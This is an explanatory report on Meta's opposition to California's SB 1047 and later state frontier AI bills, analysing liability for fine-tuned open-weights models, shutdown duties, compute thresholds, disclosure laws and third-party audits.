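# Meta's opposition to US state frontier AI bills, from SB 1047 onward

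## What are the state frontier AI bills, and why do they matter to Meta?

The US state frontier AI bills are meant to prevent disasters that the most powerful artificial intelligence models could cause or help someone cause, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack on a power grid. California's legislature passed the first of them, Senate Bill 1047, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted lighter laws, and Massachusetts legislators are negotiating over a provision that would in one respect go further. Congress has passed no equivalent. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the three state laws amount to "essentially a national framework" and apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use.

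Meta, the California company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had a particular stake in these bills because its AI strategy in 2024 rested on giving away its Llama models for anyone to download, change and build on. Its main rivals mostly sold access to models kept on their own servers. A rule that holds developers responsible for what happens after release is a greater burden for a company that gives its models away. Meta attacked SB 1047 in a five-page letter.

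### Compute, weights and copies

A restaurant is a fair comparison. Its chefs spend thousands of hours developing one recipe. If they only serve the dish, they can see what customers order, turn a customer away, or take the dish off the menu. If they print the recipe in a newspaper, readers can cook it at home. A reader can spend an evening changing it, perhaps leaving out a precaution the chefs insisted on, and pass the new version to friends. The chefs will probably never hear of it, and readers can keep cooking the dish after the restaurant stops serving it.

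The hours in the test kitchen correspond to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The recipe corresponds to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. An open-weights model is one whose developer has published those numbers. The reader's evening of changes corresponds to fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on additional data, at far lower cost than the original training. Every reader's copy is a derivative model, whether the reader left it unchanged, altered it or combined it with other software. The comparison fails in one respect, because a cook can foresee a dish from its recipe but nobody can foresee what a model will be able to do from its billions of weights. This is why the bills emphasize testing so heavily.

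A company that keeps its model's weights private runs the model on its own computers, so it can record requests, block dangerous questions and close accounts. If it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run and copy them without contacting the company, which cannot delete those copies. A licence can forbid certain uses, but the company can enforce those terms only if it learns of a breach.

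Officials in both California and New York have taken account of this. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to be able to shut down a model, but only the copies it controlled. In a memo reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, wrote that when an unaffiliated outsider has modified a model, the developer's incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows.

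Legislators use the term "frontier model" for the few general-purpose models so capable that they might contribute to mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) points out that too broad a definition burdens relatively harmless models. The three enacted laws all set the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute. SB 1047 also had rules for computing clusters able to perform at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size would take about eleven and a half days at full capacity to reach the threshold.

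Compute is a useful measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, while the model's capabilities become clear only later. But it is a rough measure of danger. In his veto message on SB 1047, quoted in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones the bill covered.

It is unclear whether California's current law covers Meta. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* lists Meta among roughly five to eight companies covered, but also states that no existing model meets the law's threshold. Figures that CSIS cite from the research group Epoch AI contradict the second claim. In May 2026, Epoch counted three models above the threshold of 10^26 operations, two from xAI, one from OpenAI and none from Meta. But these are outside estimates, and the law also covers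 a developer that has begun training a model and intends to pass the threshold. Meta easily exceeds the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a frontier developer a "large" one, with heavier duties. Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 models will be above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### The bills from 2024 to 2026

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both Californian bills. The second looks very different from the first, partly because of the veto. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described that year's bills as converging on transparency and leaving out SB 1047's liability for developers, partly in response to the controversy over it.

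New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, but Governor Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that changes a law just signed. The amended law closely tracks California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that, among other changes, New York dropped its own definition of a covered model, which had included a test of more than $100 million in computing costs, and adopted California's.

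Illinois started from the same model and added compulsory audits. Its House passed SB 315 unanimously and its Senate nearly so.

| Bill | Sponsor | Main duties of developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Sen. Scott Wiener | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; be able to shut the model down; hire an outside auditor every year | Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 |
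| California SB 53 | Sen. Scott Wiener | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents | Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Sen. Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores | As amended, largely the same as SB 53 | Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026; it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
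| Illinois SB 315 | A bipartisan group of legislators | Largely the same as SB 53, plus a yearly third-party audit from 2028 | Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026; it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Massachusetts Senate provision (Section 164 of S.3228) | Sen. Barry Finegold | Have independent evaluators assess each frontier model's catastrophic risks at least every 120 days | The Senate passed it on 24 July 2026; the two chambers were still negotiating in early December 2026 |

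The Massachusetts provision could easily fail. It is part of an economic development bill whose House version contains nothing on frontier AI. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that six negotiators have had the two versions since 30 July and that the bill fails if the chambers do not agree by 5 January 2027. On 3 December one of the six, the House budget chair, said legislators might not finish all the bills still in negotiation, while his Senate counterpart was optimistic. Governor Maura Healey, who would also have to agree, left the AI safeguards out of her own proposal.

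California may also reopen its law. On 18 November 2026, Newsom proposed mandatory third-party oversight of developers and an emergency power for the state to shut down AI systems (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier, also included outside checks and a shutdown capability, but left that capability with the developer.

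### Liability, disclosure and audits

The bills rely on three legal tools, and which ones a bill uses matters more to a company like Meta than how long it is.

Liability for harm means that a developer pays when its carelessness leads to damage. The test in SB 1047 was reasonable care, meaning what a careful person in the same position would do. The bill addressed extreme harms, such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The state's Attorney General could sue a developer that broke the rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model that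 cost $100 million to train, the bill's minimum for newly trained models, the penalty would be up to $10 million for the first violation and up to $30 million for a later one, plus any damages.

A court judging reasonable care would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. The bill made none of these factors conclusive, so a developer could not be certain in advance that it had done enough. A developer that had published its model's weights also could not correct a mistake by withdrawing the model. The bill applied before any harm occurred as well, because it prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

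Under SB 53 (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. It may not make materially false statements about any of this.

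SB 53 requires developers to publish, to report, to tell the truth and to keep to their own frameworks. Brookings overstates this when it describes the result as a duty of care that courts can evaluate, since the phrase "due care" appears in the legislature's introductory findings and not in the duties. A developer that meets all four duties has complied with SB 53 even if a third party later uses its model to cause a disaster, although a victim might still sue under ordinary negligence law. Except for incident reporting, the duties also fall due before or at release, when a developer of open weights knows as much about its model as any other developer does about theirs.

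Supporters defend disclosure as a first step. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three enacted laws, calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents SB 53 as a way to collect evidence, in which companies design their own precautions and disclose their reasoning, and public bodies check what they say. The weakness of disclosure is that most of the information comes from the company under scrutiny.

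Outside audits are meant to make up for that, but Illinois and Massachusetts use them differently. An Illinois auditor checks once a year whether a developer follows its own safety framework and makes the disclosures the law requires. The Massachusetts provision includes a similar yearly check, but it also has outside evaluators judge how dangerous a model is, regardless of the developer's framework. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, who likened the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. Fowler is right that the two differ, but he was arguing against the Massachusetts plan, and his comparison leaves out that the state could not use the findings to halt development.

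Audit requirements have been politically hard to enact. SB 1047 included a yearly audit. SB 53 and the RAISE Act each contained an audit requirement at some stage but lost it before the final text, and Illinois was the first state to enact one. Audits are also technically difficult. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest, but warns that tests that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know are notoriously hard to build. For a model with open weights, an evaluator would have to assess both the published model and what others could turn it into.

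### What counts as Meta's position

Companies seldom fight a bill only under their own name, so the evidence on Meta varies in strength. A letter Meta signed, testimony by its representative, a statement by a named spokesperson or a formal position Meta filed with a legislature counts as Meta's own position. In California, a formal position can be "oppose unless amended", which means the company would drop its opposition if the legislature made stated changes, so it would be inaccurate to report it as a wish to defeat the bill.

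A lobbying registration shows that a company paid people to work on a bill, but not whether it wanted the bill to pass, fail or have one definition changed. For example, Anthropic has argued for the Massachusetts provision and OpenAI against it, but a list of companies with an interest in the bill would not show that difference.

A trade association's position is not necessarily shared by every member. Large AI developers disagree publicly about these bills, as The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported of Massachusetts, and an association can take a position that some of its members would not. Membership or funding shows that Meta supports an organisation that is fighting a bill, but without further evidence it does not show that Meta asked it to oppose the bill. Meta's public silence on a bill is not evidence of support or opposition.

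The bills changed while companies were commenting on them, so it is fairest to judge each argument against the version before the legislature when the argument was made. Amendments to SB 53, for example, removed the independent audits due to start in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. An objection to those audits could have been accurate when a company made it but irrelevant by the time Newsom signed the bill.

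## What did Meta tell California about SB 1047?

Meta told California that SB 1047 would hold companies responsible for harm that other people did with their models, and that this would discourage them from publishing model weights. Rob Sherman, Meta's vice president and deputy chief privacy officer for policy, made this argument in a five-page letter to Senator Wiener on 25 June 2024, which also went to Governor Newsom's staff and key legislators. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta had never before publicly attacked a state's plans to regulate AI.

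Sherman wrote that Meta shared the goal of advancing "the safe and responsible development of the most capable AI models" but had "significant concerns" about how Wiener meant to achieve it. In the passages that reporters quoted, Sherman neither declared formal opposition nor offered to support the bill if it were amended. Press accounts quote and paraphrase only short parts of the letter, so they leave out some of the reasoning that connected its arguments.

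On 18 June, a week before Sherman's letter, Wiener accepted extensive amendments from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The amended bill required developers to adopt a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also had to certify their compliance every year, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. The "reasonable care" standard in the final text came later. The committee left liability, the subject that most concerned Meta, to the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which would hear the bill on 2 July, shortly after the letter arrived.

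### Sherman's arguments

Meta's first objection was about liability. GovTech's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California's AI Regulations*, a republished San Francisco Chronicle story, quotes Sherman's complaint that the bill placed "disproportionate obligations on model developers". Sherman argued that developers could be sued over uses of their models that they were not equipped to prevent, and that they would respond by keeping their models closed.

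If Meta trained a model to refuse questions about nerve agents and then published its weights, a stranger could fine-tune the refusals away and use the model to prepare an attack. Meta could not see or stop the fine-tuning, but on Sherman's reading of the bill it might still be held responsible for the deaths. The risk would be smaller for a company that kept the same model on its own servers. Whether SB 1047 worked as Sherman feared depends on how it treated derivative models, and on how much a stranger could change a model before becoming responsible for it.

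Sherman also wrote that the bill imposed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". In this debate, "open source" usually means open weights, which is the more precise term. The argument is that only a developer that still controlled its model could meet some of the bill's duties, so a developer would have to withhold the weights to comply. The press extracts do not show which duties Sherman had in mind. Trade associations had complained most about the duty to be able to shut a model down, which the amendments of 18 June limited to copies under the developer's control.

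Sherman objected that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". Sherman's premise was that nobody had yet built benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models) for the kinds of safety testing the bill required. Industry and governments were still working out which ones to use. If so, a developer could not know before release whether its tests were good enough, and the legislature was acting too early. This objection has little to do with open weights, because OpenAI and Google would have needed the same tests for models they kept on their own servers.

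Sherman noted that small companies often build on models that larger ones give away, because they cannot afford to train their own. If large developers stopped publishing weights, startups would have to buy access from the few companies that sell it. Sherman concluded that the bill "discourages a key avenue for small businesses and startups to compete", even though it did not regulate them. This argument depends on the one about liability, because startups lose nothing unless fear of lawsuits stops Meta and others from publishing weights.

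Meta also warned that the bill would harm California. A CalMatters story carried by Local News Matters quotes Sherman's prediction that it would "deter AI innovation in California", and GovTech reported Meta's claim that companies would leave the state to escape it. By this reasoning, companies could avoid the law by moving away, so California would lose an industry without making anyone safer.

None of the published extracts contains the argument that frontier AI is a matter for Congress rather than the states. Sherman came closest when he remarked that industry and governments were developing tests together. A coalition of trade associations had already made the argument in a letter of 8 May to the Senate Appropriations Committee, writing that AI safety was "appropriately being addressed at the federal level". The letter was posted by the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA,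 2024).

Meta objected mainly to the bill's testing requirements and to liability for harm. SB 1047 also protected employees who reported dangerous models to the authorities, but Local News Matters found that Meta, Google and Microsoft said little about those protections in their letters to lawmakers.

### Wiener's reply

Wiener responded the same day in a statement that the Washington Examiner quoted. "It doesn't cover startups. It doesn't ban open sourcing," the senator said of the bill, adding that only the state's Attorney General could enforce it, and only in extreme circumstances. Wiener was "grateful" for feedback and promised to keep talking to people on all sides, but warned that some in the technology industry opposed any regulation of AI, "no matter how limited or narrow".

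Sherman complained that large developers would choose to stop publishing weights, and that startups would suffer as a result. Neither of the two sentences about startups and open sourcing fully answers this complaint, because a bill can have that effect without banning open releases or applying to any startup.

Wiener gave fuller answers to the San Francisco Chronicle, as GovTech reported. Wiener called the threat that companies would leave a straw man, because the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever its offices were. Companies had made the same threat over the state's privacy law and had stayed. Wiener had also met representatives of Meta, and had amended the bill to clarify how much someone else had to change a model before its original developer stopped being liable. So by that summer Meta had put its case to Wiener in person as well as in writing. Wiener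 had accepted some limit to a developer's responsibility for modified models, but where to set that limit was still in dispute.

Nathan Calvin, senior counsel at the Center for AI Safety's political action fund, one of the bill's sponsors, was less conciliatory. He said a company that imposed such a severe risk on the public without good justification "should be prepared to take responsibility for the consequences".

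### Who spoke at the hearings

No one from Meta spoke at either of the Assembly policy hearings on the bill, according to the transcripts, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024) for 18 June and CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024) for 2 July. This is partly because each side had only two main witnesses, with about two minutes each. But anyone else could give their name, organisation and position at the microphone. Representatives of three technology industry groups, TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress, did so at both hearings. A lobbyist for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill, did so on 2 July.

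CalMatters' database page *Meta Platforms Inc. (Facebook)* also lists no testimony by Meta on SB 1047. The page covers 2015 to 2018 and the years since 2023, but its latest entry for Meta is from June 2018, so it may be incomplete. It is the only evidence that Meta did not testify before the Appropriations committees, which examine what a bill would cost the state, so that finding is less certain.

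Before Meta's letter, trade associations had made most of the industry's public arguments against the bill. The Assembly Privacy Committee's analysis of 18 June lists 19 organisations in opposition and two more that would oppose the bill unless it was amended. None of them is an AI developer, but they include the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, which suggests how widely the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had gathered support.

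The chamber provided a main witness at both hearings. On 18 June its representative, Ronak Daylami, acknowledged that the new amendments were the most substantial so far but objected that developers would still be liable for "downstream misuse", meaning harm done by others who use or build on their models. The other opposition witness, who ran a small weather-forecasting company in San Diego, feared being liable if an arsonist used one of its forecasts to choose a dry day, but conceded that the bill would not cover the company's current model.

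Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, was there to answer technical questions and took no position on the bill. Painter estimated that the safety testing took less than ten weeks for existing models and cost between a few hundred thousand dollars and several million. That would be a single-digit percentage of the cost of training a $100 million model. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, had told the Chronicle that Meta was trying to avoid spending time and money on testing. If Painter's figures were about right, the cost of testing alone is unlikely to have motivated a company of Meta's size. The possible cost of a lawsuit is a more plausible motive for opposing the bill.

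Laura Bennett, the chamber's witness at the Judiciary hearing, compared SB 1047 to a rule requiring any company that built an engine above a certain horsepower to certify that nobody could use it to build an unreasonably dangerous car. Wiener replied that the law already requires car makers to design for safety, even though drivers are also responsible for what they do. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, likened the bill to blaming a car maker for accidents in cars that drivers had modified, while Banafa thought the better comparison was a car maker whose seat belts had failed.

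The comparisons lead to different answers because they place the fault differently. Midha was thinking of a change that someone else makes, and Banafa of a flaw that the maker leaves in. An open-weights model can have both, since a stranger may remove the safeguards and the developer may have published the weights knowing how easily that could happen.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of the AI company Databricks, was the other opposition witness on 2 July. Stoica predicted that if the bill passed, everyone would be using open models from abroad within a year, probably from China, because the law would discourage Californians from building them. This resembles Sherman's argument about open releases, but Sherman's published extracts contain nothing about China.

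No developer testified against the bill, so legislators could not question one. Assemblymember Damon Connolly asked the opposition whether they had signed AI companies' voluntary safety commitments, and if not, why not. Stoica answered by proposing more research into tests and benchmarks. Meta could have answered directly. Ari Kagan, a witness for the bill's supporters, had told the Privacy Committee that Meta, Google and OpenAI had all promised similar precautions in Seoul a month earlier. On 2 July, in reply to a question about open models, Wiener also said that Meta had publicly committed to the testing.

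Supporters drew another argument for the bill from Meta's conduct. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told the Judiciary Committee that Meta had disbanded its responsible AI team and announced it on a Friday evening so that nobody would notice. He gave this as a reason not to rely on voluntary promises. His explanation of the timing is an interpretation by Meta's opponent on the bill, and no one from Meta was there to dispute it.

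### The AI Alliance

The AI Alliance objected to SB 1047 a month before Sherman did. IBM and Meta had launched the group, with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including universities, to promote open AI development. Its first statement, *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* (May 2024), goes into more legal detail than the published parts of Sherman's letter.

The statement focuses on two provisions. The first would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and everything derived from it, which the Alliance considered impossible once outsiders had downloaded the weights. The second, the "limited duty exemption", would have freed a developer from most of the bill's requirements if it could establish that its model had no hazardous capability. The developer would have had to decide this before training the model, and to count any capability that outside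 experts could bring out by fine-tuning. The Alliance argued that almost no model would qualify, since fine-tuning can add almost anything to a model.

The Alliance wanted California to regulate uses of AI instead of the development of models. If the legislature kept the bill's structure, the Alliance asked it to make the exemption workable, limit developers' duties to what they could control, and add exceptions for open-source releases. Without the limit on duties, it warned, developers would be liable for "all kinds of downstream uses". It cited Meta's Llama 3 as an example of what the bill could put at risk. People had already downloaded Llama 3 more than a million times and uploaded over 600 derivative models to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Those numbers support the Alliance's point about control, since no company could supervise so many copies, but they also show how far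 a dangerous flaw in a published model could spread.

The amendments of 18 June removed the limited duty exemption and narrowed the shutdown duty, so much of the May statement was out of date before Sherman wrote. In a later statement, the AI Alliance favoured a veto and said its concerns remained, but it mentioned neither provision. It objected in general terms that the bill would burden open-source development, deprive startups of access to advanced models and increase reliance on proprietary systems.

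The Alliance's position is close to Sherman's, and Meta co-founded the group, so the company is unlikely to have disagreed with the general argument. But the Alliance had dozens of other members with their own reasons to want open models, and Meta may have preferred different amendments from the three the group requested.

### From the letter to the veto

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also criticized the bill. In July, Fortune (2024) named him alongside two other prominent researchers, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, and listed "Big Tech" separately among the opponents, which is consistent with LeCun speaking personally. His title made the criticism more prominent but did not make it company policy, so Sherman's letter is better evidence of Meta's position.

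In late July, Wiener defended the bill before a sceptical audience at Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains startups, telling them, "I support open source." Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported that critics worried liability would deter companies like Meta from releasing open-weights models. SB 1047 would not have covered the new Llama models Meta released that week, so Meta's objection was about larger models it had yet to release.

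Meta seems to have said little more in public over the following weeks. CalMatters quoted the June letter when it surveyed the opposition in mid-August, shortly before a decisive vote in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Local News Matters reported that Meta declined to make its California policy lead, Kevin McKinley, available for comment.

Governor Newsom was an obvious person for the bill's opponents to approach, because the state Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1 in May and he had warned that month that California could put itself "in a perilous position" if it regulated too much. Meta's clearest documented approach to the governor's office is the June letter it sent to his staff.

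Other groups openly asked for a veto. Chamber of Progress' campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, argued that developers would have to certify against harm caused by any user of any app built on their models. The group also joined NetChoice, another technology trade association, and others in a letter reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. The signatories, which did not include Meta, acknowledged that Wiener had adopted several amendments in good faith, but objected that the bill still regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

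When Newsom vetoed the bill that September, he warned about smaller, specialised models. That warning does not appear in the published extracts from Sherman's letter. If anything, it supports covering more models, which Meta had not requested. The veto gave Meta the outcome its arguments supported, but it is weak evidence that those arguments persuaded Newsom.

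## Would SB 1047 have made Meta answer for models that others had modified?

SB 1047 would in many cases have made Meta answer for models that others had modified, but only if Meta had itself broken the bill's rules, for example by failing to take reasonable care before it published the weights. No version of the bill made a developer liable for misuse alone. But every version required the developer of a covered model (in the final text, one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million) to consider what others might do with it, and left the developer responsible for copies that others had fine-tuned heavily. Sherman's complaint about liability for other people's uses was therefore partly right, though it described the bill of June 2024, when Sherman wrote, better than the bill that reached Governor Newsom.

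The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) reproduces Wiener's original bill of 7 February. The version current when Sherman sent the letter was dated 20 June. It followed the amendments set out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis written for the committee's 18 June hearing. The two houses passed the final text on 28 and 29 August.

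| | 7 February | 20 June | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| When someone who fine-tunes a covered model becomes its responsible developer | Never | At 3 × 10^25 operations | At 3 × 10^25 operations, if they cost more than $10 million |
| Standard the original developer had to meet | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| What the developer had to be able to shut down | Copies in the custody or control of "a person" | The covered model, and derivatives the developer controlled | Only models and derivatives the developer controlled |
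| Harms that did not count | Those about as easy to cause without a covered model | Those caused by publicly accessible information | Those caused by information an ordinary person could reasonably find, those to which the model contributed little, and those the developer's own actions did not materially enable |

### Responsibility for a modified copy

The original bill counted any "modified or unmodified copy" of a model as its derivative, and excluded only models trained entirely independently. Even if a company had spent ten times the original training budget fine-tuning a covered model, the result would still have been a derivative. Most of the duties fell on the developer of the original model. The developer's safety protocol had to give reasonable assurance either that the developer would not "enable the production of a derivative model with a hazardous capability" or that its safeguards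 would be enough to prevent critical harm. Its tests also had to take into account fine-tuning by outside experts.

The 5 June version of the bill set the first limit: a model would no longer count as a derivative if someone fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original. Two weeks later the committee replaced the percentage with a fixed amount, 3 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least that much would have become the developer of a new covered model. "Covered model derivatives" included copies with less fine-tuning, unmodified copies, copies altered by other means, and copies combined with other software.

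The fixed amount was 30 percent of the original compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations, slightly more than before, but only 3 percent for a model trained with ten times as much compute. The change therefore reduced the responsibility of companies that trained models far above the threshold, but not of those that had only just crossed it.

Some of the best evidence for Meta's complaint comes from the committee's staff, who supported the bill and called its requirements "not onerous". They wrote that at the new limit, "responsibility for the model switches over to the party that fine-tuned the model". Below that limit, the original developer was responsible for guaranteeing the model's safety, and the staff wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible."

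They based this on how little data it takes to change a model's behaviour. According to leaked specifications, which the staff warned might be unreliable, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text. OpenAI also stated that its models' behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one 65-millionth of the original training data. The bill, however, kept the original developer responsible until someone had used almost a third of the original compute. A change in behaviour is not necessarily dangerous, and "guaranteeing" overstates a duty to give reasonable assurance. Still, the figures show that someone else could alter a model substantially with a tiny fraction of the effort needed to become responsible for it.

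The committee dealt with this by letting a new state office revise both compute thresholds from 2027. This would have helped if research had shown how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe. It also meant that a company publishing weights in 2026 could not know what the thresholds would be a year later.

Supporters presented the same division of responsibility as an advantage. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page on the bill's campaign site, said that developers of derivative models had "no new duties". This was reassuring for a startup that built on Llama, but it confirmed for Meta that almost all of the new duties would fall on the company that had trained the model. A person who used a modified copy to commit a crime would still have been responsible under existing law.

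### The cost of taking over responsibility

The final text added a second condition, under which a modifier became a developer only if the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million at average cloud prices.

If a leading AI chip of 2024 can perform 10^15 operations a second and a training run achieves 40 percent of that, each chip completes about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations would then take about 21 million chip-hours. That would cost about $42 million if each chip rents for $2 an hour, or about $83 million at $4 an hour.

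The compute condition was much harder to meet than the dollar condition. At $2 an hour, $10 million buys 5 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^24 operations, which is less than a quarter of the required amount. The dollar condition would have mattered only if the price had fallen below about 48 cents an hour, or if chips had become more than four times as fast at the same price.

Very few modifiers would have reached the limit. A company with 1,000 of these chips would have had to run them for more than two years to reach it. Hobbyists, university groups and most startups would have stayed far below it, so only the original developer would have had duties under the bill.

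### From assurance to care

The June version of the bill required a developer to give reasonable assurance that it would not "produce" a dangerous model or derivative. Reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". It is debatable whether a developer "produces" a derivative that a stranger makes, but two other duties clearly covered strangers' derivatives. The developer had to use reasonable safeguards to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm, and it could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative "can cause or enable" such harm.

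The California Legislature's 3 July version of the bill still required reasonable assurance. In August, legislators changed that standard to reasonable care and replaced the yearly certification under penalty of perjury with a signed statement of compliance to the Attorney General. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* described reasonable care as the default standard in common law and pointed out that it did not require developers to prevent all harm.

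The new standard was easier for a publisher of weights to meet. Under the June text, the developer would have had to vouch for how its model and any derivatives would turn out, including versions it would never see. Under the final text, a court would mainly have examined what the developer did before release: how it tested the model, what it found and how it responded. A developer could have met that standard even if it misjudged what others would manage to do with the model.

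The ban on risky releases also became narrower. It now applied if there was an unreasonable risk that a model or derivative "will cause or materially enable" a critical harm. Changing "can" to "will" and adding "materially" made a considerable difference, because almost any capable model can contribute something to a disaster if misused. However, the ban still did not depend on how careful the developer had been, so a developer that tested diligently but misjudged the risk might have broken it. A court would probably have considered that testing, though, when deciding whether the risk was unreasonable.

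In July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the ban did not mention private use, so its effect on companies using models in-house was unclear. The final text was broader in this respect and covered any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. This made the bill slightly more even-handed between companies that publish weights and companies that keep them, because companies that keep their weights would also have had to satisfy the test before using a model internally for other purposes.

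Throughout its revisions, SB 1047 required developers to account for modifications to their models. The final text required a protocol to describe "in detail how the testing procedure assesses the risks associated with post-training modifications". It defined those modifications to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, so a developer could not comply by testing only the version of the model that refused dangerous requests.

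### The shutdown duty

Opponents often described the bill as requiring a "kill switch" in every copy of a model. They had some reason to, because the original wording defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its derivatives on every device in the custody, control or possession "of a person". That included anyone who had downloaded the weights.

The 5 June version of the bill narrowed this to devices held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. It also exempted models that anyone could license without negotiation, which is how companies usually publish weights. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exemption was "unnecessarily difficult to interpret", and the committee replaced it with a simpler definition.

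Under the June text, a full shutdown applied to the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, and derivatives "controlled by a developer". An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so the developer did not have to be able to shut down a copy on a stranger's computer. The committee's staff confirmed that this was the intention, writing that the open-source community could "rest easy". However, the words "a covered model" were not limited to models under the developer's control until legislators added that limit in August.

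If this duty was among the "unrealistic obligations" Sherman had in mind, the objection was largely out of date by 25 June, because the developer did not have to control copies it had given away. But a developer could still be liable for publishing a model carelessly, even if it had no duty to switch off other people's copies.

### Harms that did not count

The original bill counted a harm only if it would have been "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The committee removed this test because it could excuse too much. Its staff gave the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, whose maker could argue that the stabbings might have been just as easy to commit with a knife and no robot. The June text instead excluded harm caused by information that was "otherwise publicly accessible".

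This was the only exclusion when Sherman wrote. The 3 July version of the bill added an exclusion for harms caused by a covered model combined with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute" to the software's ability to cause them. The final text also excluded harms that the developer's own "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model had not caused or materially enabled.

The last of these would have helped a company like Meta only a little, because publishing weights is a release, though it could have helped where an attacker would have succeeded anyway. The final text was stricter towards developers on public information than the June text, because it required the information to be reasonably accessible to "an ordinary person". A developer could have struggled to rely on facts scattered across specialist journals, particularly if its model had gathered them and explained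 how they fitted together.

### Who could sue, and when

Only the Attorney General could have sued a developer for breaking the bill's safety rules. Victims would have gained no new right to sue, but they could still have brought an ordinary negligence claim because the bill left other laws in place.

According to the committee staff's summary of the June text, the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction, damages, a full shutdown, and an order to delete the model and its weights, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Civil penalties had the same maximum percentages as in the final text, but these applied to the whole cost of developing the model, excluding labour.

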